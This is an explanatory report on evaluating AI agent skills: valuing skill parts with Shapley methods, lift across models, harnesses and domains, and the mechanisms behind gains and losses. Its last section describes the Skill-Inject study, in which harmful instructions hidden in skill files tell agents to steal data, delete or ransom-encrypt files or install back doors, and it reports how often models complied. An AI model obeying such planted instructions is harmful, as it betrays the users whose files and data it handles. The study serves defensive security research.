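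SkillSV can separate the effect of a unit's content from the effect of its length by scoring each partial skill twice, once with the missing units deleted and once with neutral filler of equal length in their place. A unit's *content value* is its value under filler, and its *net effect* is its value under deletion. The content value minus the net effect is the *context cost*, the harm done by the space the unit takes up. A unit with a content value of 5 points and a net effect of 3 has a context cost of 2, so the skill's author should try shortening it before considering deletion. The method assumes that the filler is harmless, as a placebo skill does. The researchers used filler on only one of their four benchmarks, where the context costs were small compared with the effects of deletion.

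### From 40,800 runs to 1,856

Suppose a skill has 50 units, and a tester wants to try 10 orders on 40 tasks with both deletion and filler. Each order has 51 stages, from the empty skill to the full one. That takes

2 × 10 × 51 × 40 = 40,800 runs

At the $6.74 per run that Opus 4.7 cost with skills in Claude Code on *SkillsBench*, the valuation would cost about $275,000.

To save money, SkillSV draws a small *window* of 8 tasks for each order and uses the same 8 at every stage. Sharing the tasks reduces noise, as pairing does in an ordinary comparison. With the smallest windows the researchers tried, sharing cut the variance to about a sixth.

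The other saving comes from stopping early. Before going through an order, SkillSV scores the full skill on the window. Once a partial skill comes within 0.05 of that score, it stops and gives all the remaining units zero for that order. In the researchers' example, this leaves about a fifth of the intermediate stages to run:

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| All stages on all 40 tasks | 40,800 |
| All stages on windows of 8 tasks | 8,160 |
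| Windows of 8 tasks with early stopping | 1,856 |

The last figure comes from the researchers' formula, 10 × 8 × (4 + 2 × 0.2 × 48), which includes 4 reference scores per order plus a fifth of the 48 intermediate stages for each of the two versions. The cost falls by a factor of 22, to about $12,500 at the same price.

Stopping early makes the estimates less precise. If each order stops after about a fifth of its stages, a typical unit is measured in only about two of the ten orders, each time on 8 tasks, and is assigned zero in the others. With pass-or-fail scoring, a score on 8 tasks moves in steps of 0.125, so a partial skill comes within 0.05 of the full skill only by matching its score exactly. This can happen by chance, and the units not yet added then lose any credit they should have received. The total credit that stopping can misassign in one order is small, but the error for a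 single unit can be larger.

### Do the values add up?

The SkillSV researchers tested the method on skills that automatic optimizers had written, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They used 12 orders and windows of 8 tasks. The four benchmarks cover mathematics (LiveMath), questions about office documents (OfficeQA), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) and household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld). They then checked whether the values of the units add up to the measured lift of the skill's content, meaning the full skill compared with its name and description alone:

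| Benchmark | Units | Measured lift | Sum of SkillSV values | Sum of leave-one-out values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 16 | +15.0 pp | +14.6 pp | −12.5 pp |
| OfficeQA | 25 | +19.8 pp | +18.8 pp | +87.5 pp |
| SpreadsheetBench | 49 | +50.0 pp | +47.9 pp | −50.0 pp |
| ALFWorld | 48 | +5.0 pp | +5.2 pp | −50.0 pp |

SkillSV's values add up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the lift, while the leave-one-out total is far off and has the wrong sign on three benchmarks. But SkillSV passes this check almost by construction. If the score goes from 40 to 47 to 45 to 60 as units are added, the steps are +7, −2 and +15, which must add up to 20 whatever each unit really contributes. Shuffling the credit at random among the units would leave the total unchanged, so the check can't show whether the right units got the credit. It does show that early stopping loses little of the total and that the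 small windows represent the full set of tasks reasonably well.

The ALFWorld figure shows how little evidence there can be for single units. Twelve orders with 8 tasks each make 96 chances to pass, and 5.2% of 96 is 5, so the method divides a net gain of five passes among nearly 50 units.

The comparison also puts leave-one-out at a disadvantage. Every sum in its column is a multiple of 12.5 points, which suggests that each removal was scored on just 8 tasks. Each difference is therefore noisy, and adding up dozens of them makes the total very unreliable. Each removal also took out every unit that depended on the one under test, so some units were counted several times. More runs would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't fix the double counting or the failure to handle duplicates and partners.

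Better evidence comes from artificial skills in which the researchers planted a redundant pair of units, a complementary pair, a harmful unit and a useless one, so they knew the right answer. SkillSV identified all the roles, while leave-one-out gave the redundant pair zero credit and counted the complementary pair twice, as in the two-skill examples. The researchers also found a redundant pair in the real spreadsheet skill. Removing either unit alone barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

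The researchers also deleted units in order, lowest value first, and scored the remaining skill on tasks they hadn't used for the valuation. The area under the resulting curve, roughly the average score during the deletions, was 0.026 higher with SkillSV's ranking than with leave-one-out's, 0.049 higher than with a model judge's, and 0.082 higher than with random deletion. These advantages are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one over leave-one-out is modest and might shrink if the leave-one-out ranking used more runs.

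### Shortening a skill by its values

An author would normally merge or rewrite weak passages as well as deleting them. In a final test, the SkillSV researchers gave a model each skill and its SkillSV report, and told it to preserve the valuable units, remove the harmful or useless ones and condense the rest. They compared the old and new versions on fresh tasks:

| Benchmark | Tokens kept | Score, old → new | Change, with 95% interval |
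|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 96% | 61.3 → 56.5 | −4.8 pp [−14.5, +4.8] |
| OfficeQA | 80% | 64.0 → 65.1 | +1.2 pp [−7.0, +9.3] |
| SpreadsheetBench | 57% | 73.6 → 73.6 | 0.0 pp [−5.0, +5.0] |
| ALFWorld | 42% | 89.1 → 87.5 | −1.6 pp [−9.4, +4.7] |

The new skills kept 69% of the tokens on average, and none of the changes in score is statistically significant. The researchers overstate this result when they call it lossless compression, because only the spreadsheet result rules out a loss of more than 5 points. The LiveMath skill may have lost 4.8 points for a 4% cut in its text. The spreadsheet result is good, since that skill kept its whole score with little more than half the text.

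Even there, it's unclear how much the values contributed, because the test didn't include a version where the same model shortened the skill without seeing them. Optimizers often produce long, repetitive skills, and a competent editor might cut 40% of one just by reading it.

### Exact values and a cheaper estimate

SkillSV's units are too numerous for exact Shapley values. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, computed exact values for three skills from SkillsBench by cutting each into a few larger blocks by hand. They then used these values to judge a cheaper estimate:

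| Skill | Blocks | Versions for exact values | Maximum versions for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory scheduling | 9 | 512 | 243 |
| Offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 300 |
| Dialogue parsing | 11 | 2,048 | 363 |

They ran every version on three test cases, so "exact" means that no combination of blocks is missing. The scores are coarse, since each can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the values may not hold for other test cases.

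BAES, the method that needs fewer tests, measures a block's effect by comparing two versions of the skill that differ only in that block. It begins with the empty skill, the full skill, every block alone and every version with one block missing. It then picks new versions that differ by one block from many of those already tested, so that each new score yields several measurements. In a pilot with ten blocks, 99 versions chosen this way gave 206 measurements, compared with 130 from adding blocks in random order. Later, BAES concentrates on blocks whose measured effects vary most or that have had few tests. On small budgets, it came closer to the exact values than four other estimation methods.

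SkillShapley describes the estimate as biased, because it deliberately samples some kinds of version more than others, and recommends it for ranking blocks. The number of versions it needs is at most three times the square of the number of blocks. For 9 blocks, that is about half of all possible versions, but for 20 blocks it is at most 1,200 instead of more than a million. Nobody can check the estimate against exact values at that size, so its accuracy on long skills is unknown.

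To test whether the exact Shapley values identify important blocks, the researchers removed the highest-ranked blocks first and plotted the fall in success rate. The rate fell faster with Shapley rankings than with leave-one-out rankings, rankings by each block's score on its own, or random removal. However, each plotted success rate is an average over all versions without the removed blocks, and the Shapley values come from the same runs, which gives the Shapley ranking a built-in advantage. SkillSV's deletion test is more convincing because it used fresh tasks.

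Leave-one-out also produced many ties, partly because there were only three test cases. Removing a block could change the score only by a multiple of one third, so many blocks got the same result. Shapley values average hundreds of these differences, so they separate the blocks more finely, though not necessarily more accurately.

The individual values suggest what kind of advice helps. One of the high-value blocks in the scheduling skill, worth 11.6 points, advises keeping a job on its original machine unless that would delay it too much, and gives a threshold for switching. A block in the offer-letter skill that explains why Word splits up its text was worth −1.9 points, which is close to zero. The researchers conclude that useful steps connect a condition to an action, while background facts rarely change what the agent does next. This conclusion is sensible, but it is based on only three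 skills.

*SkillShapley* deletes blocks without SkillSV's dependency rules, relying on the person who divides the skill to keep closely connected text together. The researchers warn that when each step in a skill depends on the one before, removing a middle step can ruin everything after it. That step will then get a high value even if any competent agent could have worked it out.

### All combinations of a few large parts

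Most authors can't test hundreds of versions, but they can divide a skill into three or four large parts. The expense skill might consist of the cost codes, the currency guide, some worked examples, and the checking script together with the step that runs it. Four parts make 16 versions, including the one with no parts.

Testing every combination of parts can be a better use of runs than leave-one-out. Suppose the author can do 240 runs and pass rates are around 50%. Leave-one-out needs five versions, with 48 runs each, and the standard error of each part's credit is about 10 pp. Testing all 16 versions leaves only 15 runs for each, but the standard error of a Shapley value is about 7.5 pp, because the results from every version are used to calculate every part's value. The same runs can also be used to estimate interactions between parts. Using the same tasks for every version would improve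 both designs.

Even then, 240 runs would reliably detect only parts that add about 20 points or more. If the whole skill has a lift of 6 points, the author should use the runs to confirm that lift before trying to divide it among the parts.

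## Why the same skill helps one agent and hurts another

Dividing a skill's lift among its parts explains the result for one agent, but another agent may get a different result from the same files. A skill that supplies a step that one model leaves out adds nothing for a model that already takes that step, and it can hurt a model that can't carry the step out.

### Differences between models and harnesses

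Across the 18 combinations of model and harness in *SkillsBench*, the lift ranged from 4.1 pp for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 pp for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands. Chance explains only a small part of this variation, because the 18 lifts have a standard deviation of 6.2 pp, while each lift has a standard error of about 3 pp (if 20% of pairs disagree).

A model's baseline pass rate, measured without skills, doesn't predict its lift well. Flash Lite had the lowest baseline, 16.0%, and gained the least. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had the highest, 51.5%, and gained 15.8 pp, close to the average. Across the 15 models in OpenHands, the correlation between baseline and lift is only −0.14.

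Three of the models also ran in their own company's harness, and all three gained more there:

| Model | Baseline and lift in OpenHands | Baseline and lift in the company's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5%, +15.8 pp | 46.8%, +19.7 pp (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1%, +11.1 pp | 43.0%, +18.2 pp (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8%, +19.0 pp | 36.0%, +24.8 pp (Gemini CLI) |

Companies may train their models to use skills the way their own harness presents them. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude models on the skill format. But the difference between two lifts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain any one of these gaps.

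Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result for GPT-5.5. They ran three models in each of three harnesses on the same 87 tasks:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1%, +11.9 pp | 30.7%, +17.2 pp | 24.1%, +19.5 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.1%, +10.3 pp | 35.6%, +14.6 pp | 36.4%, +11.9 pp |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3%, +4.6 pp | 3.4%, +13.8 pp | 13.4%, +11.1 pp |

GPT-5.5 had its smallest lift in Codex, its developer's own harness, because it already did well there without skills. Someone who chose a harness by lift would pick OpenCode over Codex, even though GPT-5.5 with skills passed only 43.7% of runs in OpenCode and 54.0% in Codex. Lift is the right measure for deciding whether to add a skill, but not for choosing the agent.

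In the runs with skills, Cheng and colleagues told the agent to consult and use them, so these lifts also include the effect of that instruction. Li and colleagues did not give their agents this instruction.

On 32 of the 87 tasks, some combinations did better with the skills and others did worse. Many of these mixed results could be chance, because each combination had only three runs with the skills and three without. If a skill had no effect and every agent passed half the time, about 95% of tasks would still show a gain for at least one of the nine combinations and a loss for another.

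### Differences between domains

The lift in *SkillsBench* also varied by the kind of work:

| Domain | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | +28.8 pp |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | +24.1 pp |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | +18.9 pp |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | +15.7 pp |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | +14.2 pp |
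| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | +12.6 pp |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | +11.6 pp |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | +9.7 pp |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help more with specialized scientific and media procedures because models learn less about them in training than about software and mathematics. This is plausible, but agents without skills didn't always score lower where skills helped more. They did better in natural science than in software engineering, and worst in finance, where skills helped less than average.

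The ranking of domains by lift is uncertain. Lifts on individual tasks have a standard deviation of at least 18 pp, so the 19.1 pp gap between the top and bottom domains is at most 2.4 standard errors. That gap is also the largest of the 28 between pairs of domains, so it is more likely to be large by chance than a gap picked in advance. Someone with a finance skill shouldn't expect a lift of 14.2 pp from it.

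### What went wrong on the tasks with losses

Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without skills on tasks where skills lowered the pass rate, and found three patterns:

- **A heavy procedure crowded out a simple one.** On a task about a car's cruise control, the skill steered agents toward a more elaborate optimization method than they needed.
- **A general recipe replaced a better habit.** On a task about translating Python code into Scala, agents did slightly better with their own direct approach.
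- **The skill required something the agent couldn't debug.** On a task about grouping observations of clouds on Mars, agents got stuck in a fragile framework or file format before they had a correct result.

The trajectories show how a skill can do harm, but not how often it does. The largest losses were 7.4 percentage points. On a task that agents pass about half the time, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the skills probably did no harm on some of the 13 tasks with measured losses.

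One of the two largest losses was on an exam-scheduling task, where Cheng and colleagues also found a clearer case of harm. The task allows any method, but its skills favor integer programming, which states the whole schedule as a set of equations for a solver. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, once by starting with a rough schedule and improving it, but timed out in all three runs with them. In one of the runs that timed out, it left some coefficients out of the formula, corrected them, and then kept debugging the search until time ran out.

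GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run its solver also stopped early, but it switched to a simpler method, kept a workable schedule and checked the files. The advice suited an agent that could recover from a failed solver. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state how much computation a procedure needs, when it applies, and what lighter method to use if it fails.

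### 98 public skills on real repositories

The skills in *SkillsBench* are better than most public ones, and reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no difference. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead started with 98 public software skills from a marketplace leaderboard and paired each with a real GitHub repository, fixed at one version.

A language model read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks that should exercise it. Each task came with acceptance criteria, which a model turned into automatic tests. The four agents were Codex with GPT-5.4 mini, Codex with Kimi K2.6, Claude Code with Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, which made 3,920 pairs of runs. The runs with the skill began with a command that loaded it, so the agents couldn't overlook it.

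The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69% of pairs, the two runs passed the same tests. The researchers classified each skill by whether its ten tasks, averaged over the four agents, changed more consistently in one direction than chance would explain:

| Classification | Skills | Largest change in tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4 | +17.7 points |
| Harmful | 2 | −17.0 points |
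| No detectable effect | 92 | |

The most helpful skill covers Viper, a software library for reading a program's configuration. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. In the other 20, they wrote their own configuration loaders, which often passed the agents' tests but failed the benchmark's. On one task, the skill raised the share of tests passed from 26.7% to 93.3%.

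The most harmful skill, for a style of Python programming called asyncio, lowered each of the four agents' scores by 16.1 to 18.6 points. The trajectories from another skill, for GitHub's automation system, show more clearly how a relevant skill can override a task's instructions. One task required four files in a folder called "ci", but the first line of the skill's template for that kind of file gives a different folder. Without the skill, Haiku put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 tests, but with it, Haiku used the template's folder and failed 14.

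Missing or misplaced files were common among the large losses. In 118 pairs, the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the baseline run. The run with the skill had missing or misplaced files in 39 of those pairs, and the baseline run had them in none of the 118. Han, Zhang and colleagues recommend general guidance over templates with fixed paths and values. A template could also leave the path blank, with an instruction to take it from the task.

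The counts of helpful and harmful skills are less reliable than these cases. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, the test would still classify up to about five of them as helpful or harmful, and it classified six that way. With ten tasks per skill, the p-value can't be lower than 2/1,024, or about 0.2%, so no skill could pass a strict correction for 98 tests. The Viper and asyncio effects are probably real because they are large and appeared with all four agents.

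For the same reason, a skill with "no detectable effect" can still change one agent's score. The 92 skills in that group include the GitHub skill, which lowered Haiku's score by 22.8 points, and a skill for the testing tool Vitest, which raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 41.3 points. Without the Vitest skill, GPT-5.4 mini installed the testing software on only four of the ten tasks and submitted untested code on the other six. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests on all ten. The other three agents already installed it nearly every time, so the skill had little to add.

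The Vitest result is better evidence than the study's overall figures that a skill's value depends on the agent. With Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. But even if the skills had no effect, chance would produce that pattern in about half of those with a measured change.

The average gain of 0.3 percentage points is far below the 16.6 in *SkillsBench*. Some of the gap comes from the selection of tasks and skills, and some from the agents' familiarity with popular programming tools. The task descriptions also included most of what the tests would check, so agents without the skill didn't have to guess its conventions, unlike agents in the study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues. The skill could therefore only help agents work out how to meet the requirements.

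### Other published skills for the same task

Cheng and colleagues also tested public skills on tasks that nobody had written to fit them. For the 23 *SkillsBench* tasks with a single skill, they searched a collection of 37,596 marketplace skills and had a model rank the five most relevant for each task. They then ran each task with the benchmark's own skill, with each of the five alternatives, and with no skill:

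| Agent | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Average of the five alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% |

The alternatives kept about two-thirds of the improvement for DeepSeek and a third for GPT-5.5, but they slightly lowered Qwen's score. A relevant public skill can therefore help, but *SkillsBench* probably overstates how much.

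One task asked the agent to clean up laboratory data with mixed measurement units. The top-ranked alternative skill converts between medical units but doesn't identify which units the data are in, so the agent had to work that out itself. The second-ranked skill had normal ranges for detecting wrong units and a rule for removing incomplete rows.

Cheng and colleagues reranked the alternative skills by how many of a task's required operations each one supports, subtracting points for conflicts with the task. The new top-ranked skills had pass rates 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points higher than the old ones. The method is sensible, but the gain is only three or four extra passes in 69 runs, so it could be chance.

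### Do skills supply missing knowledge?

The simplest explanation is that a skill helps when it contains something the agent doesn't know. The clearest examples are the SkillCenter tests with invented rules. A more realistic example is a *SkillsBench* task about hedge funds' regulatory filings. No agent passed it without the skill, but 68.5% of runs passed with it. The skill explains where to request the filings and how to compare them across quarters. In another task, agents loaded the data correctly but couldn't create an Excel pivot table. With a skill that explained how, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 40.7%.

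*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests skills for investment work, also fits this explanation. Gains were largest on subtasks with low baselines and small where agents already did well. But skills also helped most when they included code for the calculation. An agent that knows a formula may still make fewer mistakes with a tested script.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for cases where a skill lowers performance. DeepSeek did worse with the exam-scheduling skills, even though they gave it correct information about a legitimate method.

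### Do skills steady the order of work?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that skills mostly work as "procedural anchors". On this view, the agent could in principle work out what to do, but the skill keeps it to a reliable sequence of setup, tools and checks.

Researchers collected successful and failed runs of tasks from three benchmarks and had a model turn them into skills. They compared agents given these skills, agents given cleaned-up records of the same runs, and agents given neither. A model judge then read 528 matched sets of trajectories and labeled what the added material had done. It labeled 65.7% of the runs with skills as procedural anchoring and only 4.5% as supplying knowledge that the agent lacked.

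These percentages don't measure how much each mechanism contributes to lift. The agents passed 61.9% of runs with skills and 59.1% without, a difference of 2.8 percentage points, so most of the runs with an "anchor" would have succeeded anyway. The researchers had a person check how they built their list of failure types, but they report no human check of the judge's mechanism or failure-type labels on the 528 sets.

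The skills also came from agents' own earlier runs, so they could hardly contain private or specialist knowledge that no agent had found. For example, a company's cost codes would appear in such a skill only if an agent had already come across them. The 4.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about skills written by experts.

The changes in the types of failure are more informative, although the same judge labeled them:

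| Main problem in the run | Without a skill | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup of the software environment | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| A background service not running properly | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| A wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| No test of the result by running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

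Skills nearly eliminated setup failures and halved formatting failures, but they barely reduced failures from wrong algorithms. A new kind of failure, in which agents followed a skill too mechanically or not at all, offset most of this benefit. The 0.8% rate of this failure among agents without a skill must reflect labeling errors, since those agents had no skill to misapply. A small average lift can therefore result from a large benefit and a nearly equal harm.

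A side experiment tested whether any orderly plan would be enough to raise the pass rate. On 26 command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 50.0% of runs with no help and 47.7% with a short plan derived from the task's instructions. It passed 59.2% with a test-first template based on earlier runs and 79.2% with a skill based on five successful runs, but only 47.7% with a skill based on five failed runs.

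Order alone therefore didn't help, because the skill needed details that had worked before, such as which setup command succeeds. Those details are a kind of knowledge, even if the judge would label them procedure, so Jiang, Huang and colleagues haven't really separated the two explanations.

### Do skills make up for poor feedback?

The third explanation is the feedback the agent gets from its environment. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Skills Don't Help* that skills add less when feedback is consistent, well structured and fast. An agent can correct itself without instructions if a tool immediately returns a clear error, but it needs to know the right procedure in advance if mistakes stay hidden until the final grading.

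A reanalysis covered 180 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 security exercises, with tools that returned structured results. The agent passed 35 of 45 runs with almost no written guidance and 39 of 45 with the most guidance, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the guidance could have had no effect or helped more than the average in *SkillsBench*.

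The exercises also left little room for improvement, as Chacko and colleagues acknowledge. The guidance eliminated four of the ten failures, so it worked rather well if the gain is real. That is a normalized gain of 40%, compared with 25.5% in *SkillsBench*. The agents also received all the text at the start instead of opening it when needed, so the exercises tested documentation more than skills.

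Their hypothesis makes three predictions that nobody has yet tested directly:

1. On the same tasks, replacing structured tool results with raw text should increase the lift.
2. Tasks with frequent, immediate checks should show smaller lifts than tasks with one check at the end.
3. Guidance that contradicts the feedback should do harm, while guidance on things the environment can't reveal, such as a company's conventions, should help.

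The third prediction overlaps with the knowledge explanation, so the first would be the best test. An experimenter could run the same agent with clear and unclear error messages, each with and without the skill. If clear messages improve performance by 20 percentage points without the skill but only 5 with it, the skill and the messages provide some of the same help.

Existing results are mixed on whether quick feedback can substitute for a skill. Software engineering usually provides quick feedback and has one of the smaller lifts in *SkillsBench*, but cybersecurity has one of the larger ones. In the Vitest case, the skill helped GPT-5.4 mini by getting it to run the tests and see their errors, so feedback was part of how the skill worked.

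Missing knowledge has the best experimental support of the three explanations, as long as "knowledge" includes working details such as setup commands. None of the three predicts a new skill's lift well enough to replace a test.

### Why lift can shrink as models improve

If a model learns to do what a skill recommends, its score without the skill rises and the lift falls. When Kevin and colleagues compared several models in Codex, scores without skills rose sharply with GPT-5.5, so the lift shrank even though scores with skills remained high. They describe the comparison as a demonstration, not a general result about models.

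Better models don't always gain less. They may also be better at following a skill, and no amount of public training data contains a company's private rules. Suppose an older and a newer model each fill in 100 expense workbooks. These invented numbers show how many they get right:

| Workbooks | Older model, without → with the skill | Newer model, without → with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that need only careful spreadsheet work | 30 → 50 | 57 → 58 |
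| 40 that need the private cost codes | 0 → 20 | 0 → 34 |
| All 100 | 30 → 70 | 57 → 92 |

The overall lift falls from 40 to 35 percentage points. The general advice now adds almost nothing, while the cost codes add more than before because the newer model applies them more reliably. The author should delete most of the advice and keep the codes.

The measured lift from skills sometimes falls and sometimes rises from one version of a model to the next. In *SkillsBench*, it fell from 11.1 pp with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 pp with Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 pp with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 pp with M3, all in OpenHands. Both changes could be due to chance. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found larger gains for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In their tests, Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points, compared with 20.6 pp in *SkillsBench*, so a model that benefits little on one set of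 tasks can benefit a lot on another.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that several studies report larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies use different harnesses and define gain differently. The scoring method can reverse the pattern. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), skills raised every model's partial-credit score by a similar amount, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. When a run earned credit only if it met every requirement, stronger models gained more.

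Training a model to use skills can increase both its baseline and its lift. *SkillGym* (2026) trained a Qwen model on skills written by people. The model's *SkillsBench* score rose from 12.1% to 26.8% without skills and from 23.3% to 51.5% with them, so the lift grew from 11.2 to 24.7 percentage points.

Measurement errors can also make skills seem less helpful to newer models than they are. In a test of financial tasks, skills raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the newer GPT-5.4's by only 0.091. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports that 61% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run a skill's script ended in false timeouts. Correcting the timeouts and three scoring problems raised GPT-5.4's score with skills from 0.520 to 0.680. If its score without skills stayed at 0.430, the true gain was about 0.25.

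### Results from newer models

Most of the lifts above come from models that companies have since replaced. On November 19, 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, published newer scores on the benchmark by Li and colleagues. With skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at 69.8%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 66.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 65.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%.

Subtracting a baseline taken from the June paper would give an unreliable estimate of the lift, because something about the runs had changed by November. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands scored 67.3% in June but 62.2% in the November results. Scores differ even more between other studies. *Think with Skills* (2026) reports 35.0% with skills for the same untrained Qwen model that scored 23.3% in *SkillGym*, although both used Claude Code.

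Studies that tested models with and without skills show that skills still help some late-2026 models. In *Learning by Doing*, the researchers turned Claude Opus 5.5's successful runs on the tasks into skills for cheaper models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On the first of three benchmarks, the skills raised pass rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 11.9). On another, the cheaper models passed 68.5% to 92.7% of tasks without skills, which left little room for improvement. These results don't show how much skills help the strongest models, because the skills came from a stronger model than the ones tested.

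Newer models may also consult skills less often. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that improve their own work over many rounds and keep a library of skills. The older gpt-oss-120b retrieved 6.4 to 7.1 skills per prompt, GPT-6 Luna 1.2 to 1.9, and GPT-6 Sol 0.5 to 0.6. Better management of the library also helped gpt-oss-120b the most. Retrieval counts can't show whether the GPT-6 models needed less help or failed to retrieve skills that would have been useful.

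Memory could reduce lift in the same way. An agent that remembers how it solved last month's expense workbook may no longer need the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether memory alone could replace a skill.

Kevin and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on a schedule after model updates. The tester has to rerun the baseline as well as the runs with the skill, because a new model can change both scores.

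## Measuring the danger from malicious and unsafe skills

A skill can raise an agent's pass rate and also send the user's files to a stranger. Skill lift measures only the first effect. For example, a verifier that checks a finished workbook doesn't detect whether the agent also uploaded the user's receipts. Measuring the danger requires different tests and graders, and often many more runs.

### Why an agent follows a skill's text

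A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page and hope an agent reading it will obey. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Many defenses try to separate the user's instructions from outside data and train the model to obey only the instructions.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach doesn't work for skills, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The agent would have to tell bad instructions from good ones, which often depends on facts it doesn't have. For example, uploading every finished report to a certain server is routine or theft depending on whether the company owns the server.

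Skills also start with a lot of authority. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill's text has the same status as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before any request, and that nothing marks the text as an outsider's work. Installing an image converter may in practice let it do anything the agent can do, in every later session, even if its author changes the files afterwards. The format lets authors list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this list, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

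Scripts are even harder for the agent to judge, because it normally sees only their output.

### A harmful skill with a good lift

Suppose the expense skill raises the pass rate from 50% to 80%. Someone then publishes a copy with one extra step that sends the receipts to an outside server. The agent fills in the workbook just as well, so both versions have a lift of 30 percentage points. More runs wouldn't reveal the difference, because the verifier doesn't check network traffic.

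An unsafe skill can still get a good overall score, even when that score includes safety. In the ACES composite of Kevin and colleagues, security is one of six equally weighted scores. Suppose a skill raises the other five by 0.3 each but lowers the security score from 1 to 0. The composite lift is (5 × 0.3 − 1) / 6, or about +0.08. This is above NVIDIA's threshold of 0.05, so the skill would look helpful despite failing every security check.

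### What Skill-Inject measured

Schmotz and colleagues added harmful instructions to 23 skills for tasks such as editing documents and handling payments. Thirty were obviously harmful, such as to delete all the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. Another 41 were *contextual*, meaning they would be legitimate in some organizations and harmful in others. Combining the instructions with ordinary user tasks gave 202 test cases. The most common aims were to steal data, bias the agent's output and install a back door, which gives an attacker lasting access.

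The tests covered 12 models in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. For the contextual instructions, each agent worked under three conditions: with no relevant policy, with a company policy that forbade the action, and with one that authorized it. A model judge then checked the output, the remaining files and a log of the agent's commands for signs that the agent had carried out the added instruction.

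The middle columns show how often that happened for eight of the models:

| Model | Obvious attacks | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorized | User's tasks completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 96.1% |
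| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 89.6% |

For contextual attacks with no policy, the paper's text gives a range of 41% to 79%, but its detailed results, which the table uses, run from 8.6% to 67.6%.

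Gemini 3 Flash completed 93.5% of the users' tasks but also carried out about two-thirds of the contextual instructions. On task success alone, it would have ranked among the best agents. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 completed slightly more tasks and carried out far fewer attacks, so high task success didn't require obeying harmful instructions.

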